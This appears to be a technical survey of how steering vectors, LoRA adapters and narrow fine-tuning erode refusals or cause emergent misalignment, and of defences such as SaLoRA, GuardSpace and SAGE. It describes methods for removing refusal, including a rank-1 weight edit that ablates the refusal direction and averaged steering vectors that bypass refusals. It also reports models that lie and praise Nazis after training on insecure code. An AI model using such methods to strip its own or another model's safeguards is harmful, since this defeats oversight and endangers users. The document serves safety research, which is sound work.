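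A steering vector's effect depends on its source as well as its purpose. *SteeringSafety* built its vectors from ordinary models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took its vectors from models that had been narrowly trained on bad examples, and those vectors made a model's answers harmful more broadly.

The evidence on the effect of model size comes only from small models. Social behaviours were the most sensitive to suppressing refusal in Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and none of the benchmark's models generates reasoning before answering.

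Steering against hallucination or bias changed refusals by less than one point on average. Random vectors reduced Llama's refusals by 5 points in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, but those vectors were probably much stronger, relative to the activations, than any the filter would have allowed. The benchmark also used only plain harmful requests, on which Goyal and Daumé's vectors had looked about as harmless on average.

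## Adapters trained on harmless tasks

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but many developers change them by training an adapter on a task such as solving maths problems or sorting news articles. The training examples contain no harmful requests, so the training neither rewards nor penalises refusals. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals. Later measurements on adapters range from a large drop in refusals to no drop.

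### How much refusal an adapter costs

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with helpful answers, and on a set of common-sense questions. It then sent the models harmful requests from AdvBench, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems from GSM8K, and *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AG News, where the model sorts articles by topic. These two papers counted the answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model flagged.

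| Model | Harmless training data | Adapter rank | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 16 / 32 | 0.0% | 23.7% / 31.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 16 / 32 | 0.0% | 15.7% / 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 16 / 32 | 1.4% | 11.7% / 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 16 / 32 | 47.8% | 82.5% / 71.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Common-sense questions | 16 / 32 / 64 | 0.0% | 7.8% / 5.8% / 8.5% |
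| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | probably 8 | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | AG News | 8 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The rank for GSM8K is a guess. Several of Zhang and colleagues' results for ordinary adapters match those in *AsFT* to two decimal places, so they probably come from the same rank-8 runs. The percentages in the last two rows fit a test of 250 requests, in which case training on GSM8K raised the number of harmful answers from 6 to 22.

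Larger adapters did not consistently weaken safety more. When the adapters were trained on Alpaca, doubling their rank from 16 to 32 led Llama-2-7B to give more harmful answers but led the other three models to give fewer.

The training data seem to matter more. At rank 16, Llama-2-7B gave three times as many harmful answers after training on Alpaca as after training on the common-sense questions. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to answer whatever it is asked, in full sentences. The preference-trained adapter of He and colleagues similarly learned only from cases where answering was right. However, Alpaca is also the larger dataset, so the model trained on it for longer.

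*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also found that harmless data alone weakened safety inconsistently, depending on the dataset and training settings. Its main tests therefore mixed in 5% unsafe examples, and most research on protecting adapters uses a similar mixture. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 5% of their maths problems with harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers after training rose from 8.8% to 40.8%. Good results on such a mixture therefore mainly show that a method resists harmful data.

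### What changes inside the model

To find out why refusals weaken, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each layer of the original Llama-2-7B to distinguish harmful requests followed by refusals from harmless exchanges. On models with an Alpaca adapter, the same classifiers lost more than 10% of their accuracy at every layer. Li and colleagues conclude that training changes the features that normally trigger a refusal, so the rest of the mechanism no longer responds.

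This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that classifiers trained before harmless fine-tuning still recognised harmful requests afterwards. But Cao and colleagues read the activations at the end of the request, while the SaLoRA classifiers used examples that included the refusal. Training may have disturbed the features for refusing but not those for recognising harm. The information may also have survived in a different form, since an old classifier fails if training merely rotates the features it relies on.

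Harmless examples can disturb these features because they use some of the same weights. Take a layer with output Y = (W + ΔW)X, where X holds the activations for the training examples. If G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to Y, the gradient with respect to the adapter's update ΔW is GXᵀ. Now let W_S be the part of W that responds most to harmful prompts. Its overlap with the gradient is

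W_S(GXᵀ)ᵀ = W_S X Gᵀ

If harmless inputs also activate W_S, then W_S X is not zero, and the overlap generally isn't either. Li and colleagues prove that the overlap's size is at least the size of W_S X multiplied by the smallest singular value of G. This bound is uninformative when that singular value is zero. It also applies only to a single training step and doesn't show whether that step weakens or strengthens refusals.

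Their remedy, SaLoRA, places a fixed matrix C after the adapter:

output = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x, with C = I − UUᵀ

B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values, and subtracting them leaves the model unchanged at the start of training. The columns of U are the 32 output directions that account for most of the layer's response to about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals. Training adjusts A and B but never C, so the adapter can't add anything to the layer's output along those 32 directions. For example, if the first of two output coordinates is protected, an update of (−0.5, 1) becomes (0, 1).

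After training on Alpaca at rank 16, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers at a rate of 3.5% with SaLoRA and 23.7% with ordinary adapters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 2.9% and 11.7%. The old classifiers also worked about as well after SaLoRA training as before. In Mistral, harmful answers fell from 47.8% before any training to 31.7% with SaLoRA, so the method must do more than preserve refusals in that model. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety features gain influence as training weakens other features. They didn't check whether Mistral also refused more harmless requests.

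The researchers used 70% of a collection of harmful prompts to build C and the other 30% for testing, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar requests. SaLoRA also remained effective in Llama-3.1-8B when they appended an optimised jailbreak suffix to the requests.

The restriction makes the task harder to learn. With ordinary starting values, SaLoRA did worse than a standard adapter on the common-sense tests. Li and colleagues fixed this by choosing starting values from directions that the task data use heavily. SaLoRA then averaged 62.9% accuracy at rank 16, compared with 59.2% for the standard adapter, but more than half of the gain came from one of the eight tests.

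### Repairing the adapter layer by layer

A developer can also train an ordinary adapter and correct it afterwards. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this one layer at a time. For each layer it computes

V = W_aligned − W_base

where W_aligned comes from the chat model and W_base from the version before chat and safety training. V records what that training changed, and Safe LoRA treats it as a guide to the directions that matter for safety. The program projects the adapter's update onto the space that V spans and compares the result with the original update. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it keeps only the projection. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

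SPLoRA, by Ao and colleagues (2025), uses a distance measure to find the layers where the adapter is most likely to harm safety. It then removes the adapter from those layers, which restores their original weights.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions. They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices, using 19,000 instructions with checkable constraints and 1,000 unsafe examples. Each cell gives the instruction-following score, then the attack success rate on AdvBench.

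| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 73.6% / 2.7% | 76.5% / 2.5% |
| Ordinary adapter | 83.0% / 60.6% | 84.4% / 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% / 62.1% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% / 52.3% | 86.8% / 50.2% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% / 40.6% | 85.0% / 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% / 1.7% | 85.8% / 1.4% |

Safe LoRA restored Gemma's safety almost completely but did not improve Llama's. Its threshold may explain the failure on Llama. At another published setting, the method changed so few parts of the adapter that it had almost the same result as no correction. SaLoRA did much worse here than in its original tests, but the training data now included harmful examples, and the researchers built its fixed matrix from 64 safety examples instead of about 300. They also detected refusals by matching phrases, which can overstate attack success.

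CSULoRA, their own method, shrinks the doubtful parts of an update instead of removing them. It finds the main output and input directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its squared size, and uses them to divide the adapter's update into four parts. One part lies within both sets of directions, two lie within one set only, and the fourth lies outside both. CSULoRA keeps the first part whole and multiplies each of the others by

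1 / (1 + E / E_ref), where E_ref = E_both + 0.05 · E_total

E is the squared size of the part being scaled, E_both is the squared size of the part inside both sets, and E_total is the sum of all four squared sizes. If the part outside both sets has a squared size of 7 and the other three have a squared size of 1 each, E_ref is 1.5. The method then multiplies the outside part by 0.18 and each of the two mixed parts by 0.6.

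The impressive attack success rates may have little to do with the choice of directions. When most of an adapter lies outside the favoured directions, this rule makes the whole adapter much weaker, and a weaker adapter would do less damage anyway. The comparison lacks a fair control, such as an ordinary adapter scaled down to the same size. In Llama, CSULoRA kept only 60% of the improvement in following instructions, as expected if the adapter had simply become weaker, but in Gemma it kept all of the improvement.

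SPLoRA is the only method here that selects layers without changing the direction of the update in the other layers, and it barely helped. This is only weak evidence that the layer is not the main factor, because a different choice of layers could have worked better.

### Constraining the direction of the update

Yang and colleagues moved a model's weights along each of two directions and measured how far they could go before the model became unsafe. One was the alignment direction, the difference between chat and base weights that Safe LoRA also uses. The other was the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the weights. A larger number means the weights moved farther before the model became unsafe.

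| Direction of the move | Llama-2 | Qwen-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerated moves 13 to 67 times as long in the alignment direction as in the direction of harmful training. Yang and colleagues call the safe region a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and steep-sided in another. It has a limit, because moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction leads to the base model. The experiment shows that distance alone doesn't determine the damage. However, harmless training may move the weights in a different direction from the harmful training used in the experiment.

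Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty to the training loss for any part of the update that lies outside the alignment direction:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², with C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

Here d is the alignment direction and C projects onto it. On AG News with 10% harmful examples, the penalty reduced harmful answers in Llama-2-7B from 17.6% to 4.0% without changing accuracy. Without the harmful examples, the rate was already low, and the penalty reduced it from 2.4% to 1.6%.

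The effect of this penalty depends on how one interprets d. If d is one long vector containing all the weight differences, almost any update is nearly at right angles to it, because there are millions of other directions. The penalty then applies to nearly the whole update and mainly keeps it small. If d is a square matrix of full rank, C is the identity matrix and the penalty is zero. The penalty can target safety specifically only if d represents a limited set of directions, such as the dominant ones that CSULoRA uses.

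Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite penalty, on movement along the alignment direction, and it didn't reduce harmful answers at any strength. They take this as evidence that the direction matters. But if ordinary updates hardly move along that direction, penalising the movement would change little, and the comparison can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, provides better evidence. It restricts what the adapter can read, whereas SaLoRA restricts what it can write. The program runs the original model on harmful prompts, collects each layer's input activations as the columns of a matrix X, and computes

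XXᵀ = QΛQᵀ

Q̂ = the columns of Q with an eigenvalue of zero

P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

The columns of Q̂ are directions that the harmful prompts never use. P keeps the part of an input that lies along them and removes the rest. The adapted layer then computes

output = (W′ + BAP)x, with W′ = W − B₀A₀P

For any harmful prompt in the collection, Px = 0, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output, however much training has changed A and B. Suppose harmful prompts use only the first two of three input coordinates. For a harmful input (3, 2, 0), the adapter receives (0, 0, 0). For a maths problem (1, 0, 4), it receives (0, 0, 4) and can learn from the third coordinate. This holds at every layer, because if the first layer's output is unchanged for a harmful prompt, the next layer receives its usual input, and so on.

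The guarantee doesn't extend to every harmful request. A disguised request with the input (3, 2, 1) would get past P through its third coordinate. The exact guarantee is also hard to achieve with many prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 520, and if each has more than eight tokens, together they produce more activation vectors than the 4,096 input dimensions of most matrices in Llama-2-7B. Few eigenvalues, if any, are then likely to be exactly zero, so a program has to treat very small ones as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

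After training on harmless maths problems from GSM8K, a model using GuardSpace gave harmful answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for an ordinary adapter and 2.4% before training. It also solved slightly more of the maths problems than the ordinary adapter did, 26.0% compared with 24.6%.

GuardSpace also takes the adapter's starting values from the parts of each weight matrix that respond least to harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples.

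| Version | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting values only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Restricted inputs only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

With the same model, data and starting values, restricting the input directions cut harmful answers from 52.0% to 3.6%. The damage an adapter does to safety therefore depends heavily on which input directions it can use. It also depends on how many harmful prompts are used to build P. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, and with more than 220 the rate settled at 4% to 6%.

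The starting direction has a smaller effect than a constraint that lasts throughout training. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts from the strongest directions of each weight matrix. In Li and colleagues' tests on Alpaca, it led to harmful answers more often than standard LoRA in all eight combinations of model and rank, though the difference was usually only a few points. On the common-sense data at rank 16, it led to harmful answers slightly less often.

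### Moving the task out of the weights

If the direction of a change matters, it may be safer to learn the task directly in the activations, where researchers have already located refusal. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation*, from ICLR 2026, introduces SAGE, a method that does this. SAGE first estimates a set of refusal directions. It then trains edits that add to activations or rescale them, uses gates to control where each edit applies, and confines every edit to the space at right angles to the refusal directions.

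*Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* reports results from training Llama-3.1-8B on small amounts of data from ARC, a set of school science questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. SAGE was competitive with standard adapters on these tasks, and attacks using three sets of harmful requests consistently succeeded less often against it. Accuracy also stayed competitive on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

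This is one of the few direct comparisons between weight changes and activation changes on the same task. However, SAGE differs from an adapter both in where it acts and in its constraint, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The researchers also compared SAGE with unconstrained activation edits made in the same place, and SAGE again had lower attack success, which in this case was due to the constraint.

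SAGE's result is better than the steering studies would suggest. When Li and Kasneci removed the standard refusal direction from finished steering vectors, they undid less than half of the harm. SAGE protects several directions instead of one and applies the constraint from the start of training, which may explain the difference. However, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that an edit at right angles to the refusal direction at one layer can still affect refusal at later layers.

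Safety token regularisation applies its constraint to the network's output. It trains an ordinary adapter while holding the logits of refusal tokens steady, so the weights can change in any way that doesn't shift those logits. This makes sense for models whose refusals depend on the first few words of the response.

However, the refusal rate can fall even when refusal logits stay the same, because a token's probability also depends on the logits of other tokens. If training raises the logit of "Sure" and leaves that of "Sorry" unchanged, the model refuses less often, just as it did with a fixed bias on "Sure". A constraint on the probability of refusal would detect this change, unlike one on the refusal logit alone.

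### Adapters that teach refusal

Low-rank updates have an advantage when the aim is to add refusals. Reasoning models often become less safe as they learn to reason, and training them afterwards to refuse harmful requests tends to damage their reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether adapters avoid this damage. They trained three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training data paired harmful requests with a short thought about not answering and a refusal.

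Full fine-tuning made the models safer but less accurate in mathematics, science and programming. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept most of their accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly in some cases, such as programming in the 14B model, and the 7B model had slight gains.

Over-refusal probably caused part of the drop in accuracy after full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming questions unless the test supplied the beginning of the answer. A model that refuses may still be able to write the program.

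Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found the same pattern in ordinary chat models. They trained the models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, without any general data. Each cell shows the success rate of a separate set of jailbreaks, followed by accuracy on MMLU and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
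| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% / 70.4% / 71.2% | 0.05% / 67.2% / 60.4% | 7.80% / 69.5% / 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% / 54.5% / 45.8% | 0.05% / 9.3% / 32.6% | 0.45% / 53.5% / 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70% / 56.8% / 10.0% | 0.00% / 6.3% / 0.4% | 7.15% / 53.4% / 12.6% |

The fully fine-tuned Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU, far below the 25% that guessing would give, so it can't simply have forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues read replies from the fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral and found that both often refused harmless instructions. The adapters avoided most of this. In Qwen and Mistral they also stopped fewer jailbreaks than full fine-tuning did, so part of their advantage in those models may come from a weaker push towards refusal. In Llama the two methods were almost equally safe.

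Mixing 12,000 general examples into full fine-tuning protected Llama's abilities better but left jailbreak success at 15.3%. The adapter had a much better balance without any general data.

The adapters changed most layers more than full fine-tuning did, so small weight changes don't explain the result. Mou and colleagues attribute it to the direction of the changes. They compared the eight main input directions of each update with those of the original weights. The highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. From this, they infer that the adapter works in a separate space and doesn't interfere with existing abilities.

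The low similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, eight random directions would also overlap little with the eight strongest ones. Real inputs also contain many directions at once, so two parts of a matrix can both respond to the same prompt. A more direct measurement showed that the adapters moved activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, but more on jailbreaks.

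Mou and colleagues trained one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples. Both were more disruptive than the refusal adapter, lowering general performance more and overlapping more with the original weights.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also compared layers under nearly equal conditions, which the studies of harmless training don't do. In the 48-layer 14B model, they trained rank-1 adapters on the same type of MLP matrix in layers 5 to 20, 17 to 32 or 25 to 40. The middle set gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, close to that of adapters in all layers. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors also affected Llama's refusals most in the middle layers. The layer therefore affects how easily an update can change refusal, although the evidence concerns adding refusals and not losing them by accident.

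### Why low rank does not protect refusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the advantage of adapters with a simplified linear model that has already learned one task and then learns another, where the two tasks use separate directions. If the adapter's rank r is at least the rank r_new that the new task needs, the loss on the old task is at most about

K · (r − r_new) / D

K is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. It is the sum of the squared singular values of the old task's weight matrix, divided by the largest squared singular value. D is 100 for a task with 100 equally important directions and close to 1 for a task with one dominant direction.

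Suppose the new task needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4. At worst, the three spare ranks overwrite three directions of the old task. If D is 100, the loss is at most 3% of K. Reasoning may be spread over many directions, which would explain why it survives. As a test, the researchers added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B, a small chat model without reasoning training, and found that adapters no longer offered a good balance. They attribute this to instruction-following needing fewer directions than reasoning. But Mou and colleagues succeeded with chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which doesn't fit that explanation well, and model size may matter more.

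The same formula provides no useful guarantee when the old ability is refusal. If refusal depends on about one direction, a single spare rank is enough to overwrite it. D is then close to 1, and the bound for a rank-4 adapter is 3K, which is more than a complete loss of the ability.

Arditi and colleagues' weight edit shows that this can happen in a real model. To remove the refusal direction r̂ from everything a matrix W writes, they replaced W with

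W − r̂r̂ᵀW = W + BA, where B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW

Adding a rank-1 adapter to every matrix that writes to the residual stream can have the same effect as directional ablation, which stopped most refusals but barely changed exam scores. A rank-1 adapter can therefore remove refusal even when it is too small to damage a broad ability.

Harmless training data doesn't specifically reward this edit, but it doesn't penalise it either. Training on Alpaca rewards the model for answering every instruction, and weakening refusal is one way to make it more willing to answer. Training on AG News rewards little beyond labelling each article with the right topic, which may be why the AG News adapter left Llama-2's refusals unchanged.

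## Narrow training that changes a model's values

Alpaca and AG News contain no bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on examples that are bad in one narrow way can do far more than weaken a model's refusals. It can also make the model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

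Their main test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck and what the model would ask for if it had one wish. A safe model has no reason to refuse these questions, so a loss of refusals doesn't explain a harmful answer. In most later studies, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The misaligned models were also less honest than the original model. Dubiński and colleagues cite an accuracy of 47.4% on TruthfulQA, below that of the original.

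Two control datasets did not seem to cause broad misalignment, which suggested that the context of the bad code mattered. One contained secure code, and in the other the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. But when Dubiński and colleagues retested the second dataset in GPT-4.1 and added a note about preparing class materials to each question, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same note, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code.

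### How small the update can be

In the original experiments, the effect was strong in GPT-4o and much weaker in open Qwen models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) then replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this line of work produced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers.

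A rank-1 adapter on a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has only 10,240 numbers, but it can still have a large effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with the scaling factor from the earlier work, which multiplies the adapter's output by 256. Training on risky financial advice misaligned the model both with this adapter and with rank-32 adapters on all the usual matrices.

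The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the training data. Kaczér and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on four narrow datasets. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions 0.08% of the time. The rate rose to 4.0% after training on insecure code, 19.8% after bad medical advice, 25.3% after bad legal advice and 26.3% after bad security advice.

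### Why the general change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by giving bad advice only about medicine, but it usually becomes misaligned more generally. Soligo and colleagues (2026) explain that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one topic and is a more stable solution.

A rank-1 adapter, which adds b(aᵀx), illustrates this. Suppose b pushes the answer towards harmful advice. The input x has two entries, one for any request for advice and one for medical topics. A medical question is (3, 1) and a question about money is (3, 0). To fit the training data, the adapter needs aᵀx = 1 on the medical question.

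- With a = (0, 1), the adapter does this and leaves the money question alone.
- With a = (0.3, 0.1), it also does this, but it pushes the money question by 0.9.

The second vector is about a third as long as the first. Gradient descent starting from a = (0, 0) will reach it, because each step changes a in proportion to the training inputs, which all point along (3, 1). The training data does not penalise the effect on the money question.

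The example also implies that misalignment should fade as prompts become less like the training data. For a request to write code, at (0.5, 0), the push is only 0.15. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They measured how far each of 822 prompts from real users lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts that lay farther away got less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model.

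The form of a request seems to affect misalignment more than its subject does. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code to complete instead of advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 datasets. In Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment spread more to prompts that shared the training task than to prompts that shared the topic. It also spread readily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. So a developer who has trained a model on faulty medical summaries should test its summaries of other subjects as well as its other answers about medicine.

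### One direction or several

If different narrow datasets push a model in the same direction, a developer could watch for that direction or remove it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models by subtracting average activations. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with datasets that differed more in form. The aesthetic dataset in the table teaches a model unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

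| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

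The shared direction therefore seems to reflect conversational training data, not misalignment in general. Ablating a direction taken from a different model can even increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Ablating a random direction at the same layer would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction. Either way, a filter built from one known case of emergent misalignment could make another case worse.

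### Moving the change from weights to activations

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* turns the effect of narrow fine-tuning into a steering vector. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding prompts, without the answers, and computed for each layer ℓ

v_ℓ = average over prompts of [average over tokens of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)]

They then used these vectors to steer the original model, whose weights had not changed. In the main tests, they steered two to four neighbouring layers at strength α = 3 while the model read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. The table shows how often the models gave answers that were both harmful and coherent on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT and the 300 in HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

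| Model | Steered layers | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.0% / 0.3% | 11.5% / 21.7% | 18.2% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11–12 of 32 | 0.3% / 0.0% | 13.4% / 26.3% | 19.8% / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22–25 of 64 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22–25 of 64 | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16–19 of 48 | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
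| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–13 of 32 | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.5% / 34.0% |

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in every model, and the researchers conclude that it carries the greater risk. Steered models' answers were also more usable, since fine-tuned models often included irrelevant code and steered models did so much less.

But the two changes differ greatly in size. A strength of 3 triples the average shift that fine-tuning causes. Each v_ℓ also includes the changes from all layers up to ℓ, so steering four neighbouring layers adds much of the same shift four times. If the four vectors were identical and the layers between them did nothing, the total would be 12 times the fine-tuning shift. The adapter, however, acts on every token of the answer and can respond to the input. The experiment shows that adding a vector to the activations can reproduce the damage, but it does not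 show that changing activations is more dangerous than changing weights by an equal amount.

The researchers steered layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B at different strengths. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 8.6% at 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. The rate fell because most answers became incoherent, not because the model became safer. At a strength of 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent.

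The evidence about layers is weaker. The paper describes middle-to-late layers as the most effective, but its main comparison covers only layers 19 to 25 of 64, about 30% to 40% of the way through the network.

| Steered layers in Qwen3.5-27B | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|
| 19–23 | 10.2% |
| 21–24 | 14.4% |
| 22–25 | 33.6% |
| 24–25 | 0.3% |

The last group contains only two layers, so its low rate may reflect a smaller total change. The rate for layers 22 to 25 is also 10 points higher here than in the main results, despite the same stated settings, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The highest rate for this model, 37.4%, came from layers 0 to 15. Nobody tested the second half of the network, so these results can't show whether a late edit would be safer.

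A control experiment supports the idea that the vector's content matters. The researchers built a vector in the same way from a Qwen3.5-27B model fine-tuned on secure code, and it produced no harmful answers. But they didn't rescale the vectors to a common length, so this one may have been weaker. The secure-code model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.0% of the HEx-PHI requests, about half the rates after fine-tuning on insecure code. Much of the damage from fine-tuning may therefore have little to do with the code being insecure, just as harmless training data can weaken refusals.

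The researchers also report that the harmful change has a low-rank structure. They combined the main directions in which the shift varies between prompts into one vector of the usual length. A vector made from one direction had no effect, while one made from ten produced harmful answers to 13.4% of requests. But they had first subtracted the average shift, which is a single vector at each layer and did more damage on its own. The low-rank result therefore describes what is left after removing the most effective direction.

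### Lost refusals or changed values

StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of harmful requests, so these rates measure lost refusals more than changed values. A model can start explaining how to remove a watermark from a copyrighted image without developing new values, such as admiration for dictators.

The two kinds of damage can occur separately. Rao and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on their models and saw no strong sign of misalignment, although the models gave harmful answers to Betley's open-ended questions. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions and leaves the handling of harmful ones largely intact. Secure-code training seems to have the opposite effect, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two different models. The training weakened refusals in Qwen3.5-27B, while the secure-code versions of GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned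 answers to the open-ended questions. To find out whether the extracted vectors change values, researchers would have to ask the steered models questions that need no refusal.

### Whether narrow vectors generalise

Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan (2025) used gradient descent to find steering vectors that made a model write vulnerable code. Their method needs only one training example. The vectors also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts.

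Korznikov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. An autoencoder feature that made Llama comply with a harmful request in one category was barely more likely than usual to make it comply with one in another category.

Differences in how the teams built their vectors probably explain most of the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues used random directions and autoencoder features, neither built from a narrow task, and checked afterwards which requests happened to get through. Dunefsky and Cohan searched for a vector that produced bad behaviour, and the extracted vectors came from a model that had learned that behaviour.

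An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports this explanation. They took 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the bomb-making request, averaged them and scaled the result to length one. In most models, the averaged vector worked on many more of the other requests than a single random vector did. This may be because averaging preserves what the vectors share and shrinks what is random. Suppose each successful vector has a component of 0.05 along a direction that weakens refusal in general, and is otherwise random. Averaging 20 of them keeps the 0.05 but shrinks the random part from about 1 to about 0.22. Rescaling to length one then raises the shared component to about 0.22, more than four times its original size. The extracted vectors are also averages, taken over thousands of prompts.

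Averaging isn't essential, since Dunefsky and Cohan needed only one example. Researchers selected or trained all the broadly effective vectors for bad behaviour. They also defined generalisation differently. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a vector that defeats one refusal defeats another, while Dunefsky and Cohan tested whether a vector for bad code changes answers about other subjects. No study has tested both kinds of vector at the same layer and strength on the same questions, so differences in strength may also contribute to the different results.

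### Attempts to keep the change narrow

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways of changing training so that the model learns only the narrow behaviour. They kept the bad training data because a method that only stops the model from learning would also fail on useful tasks.

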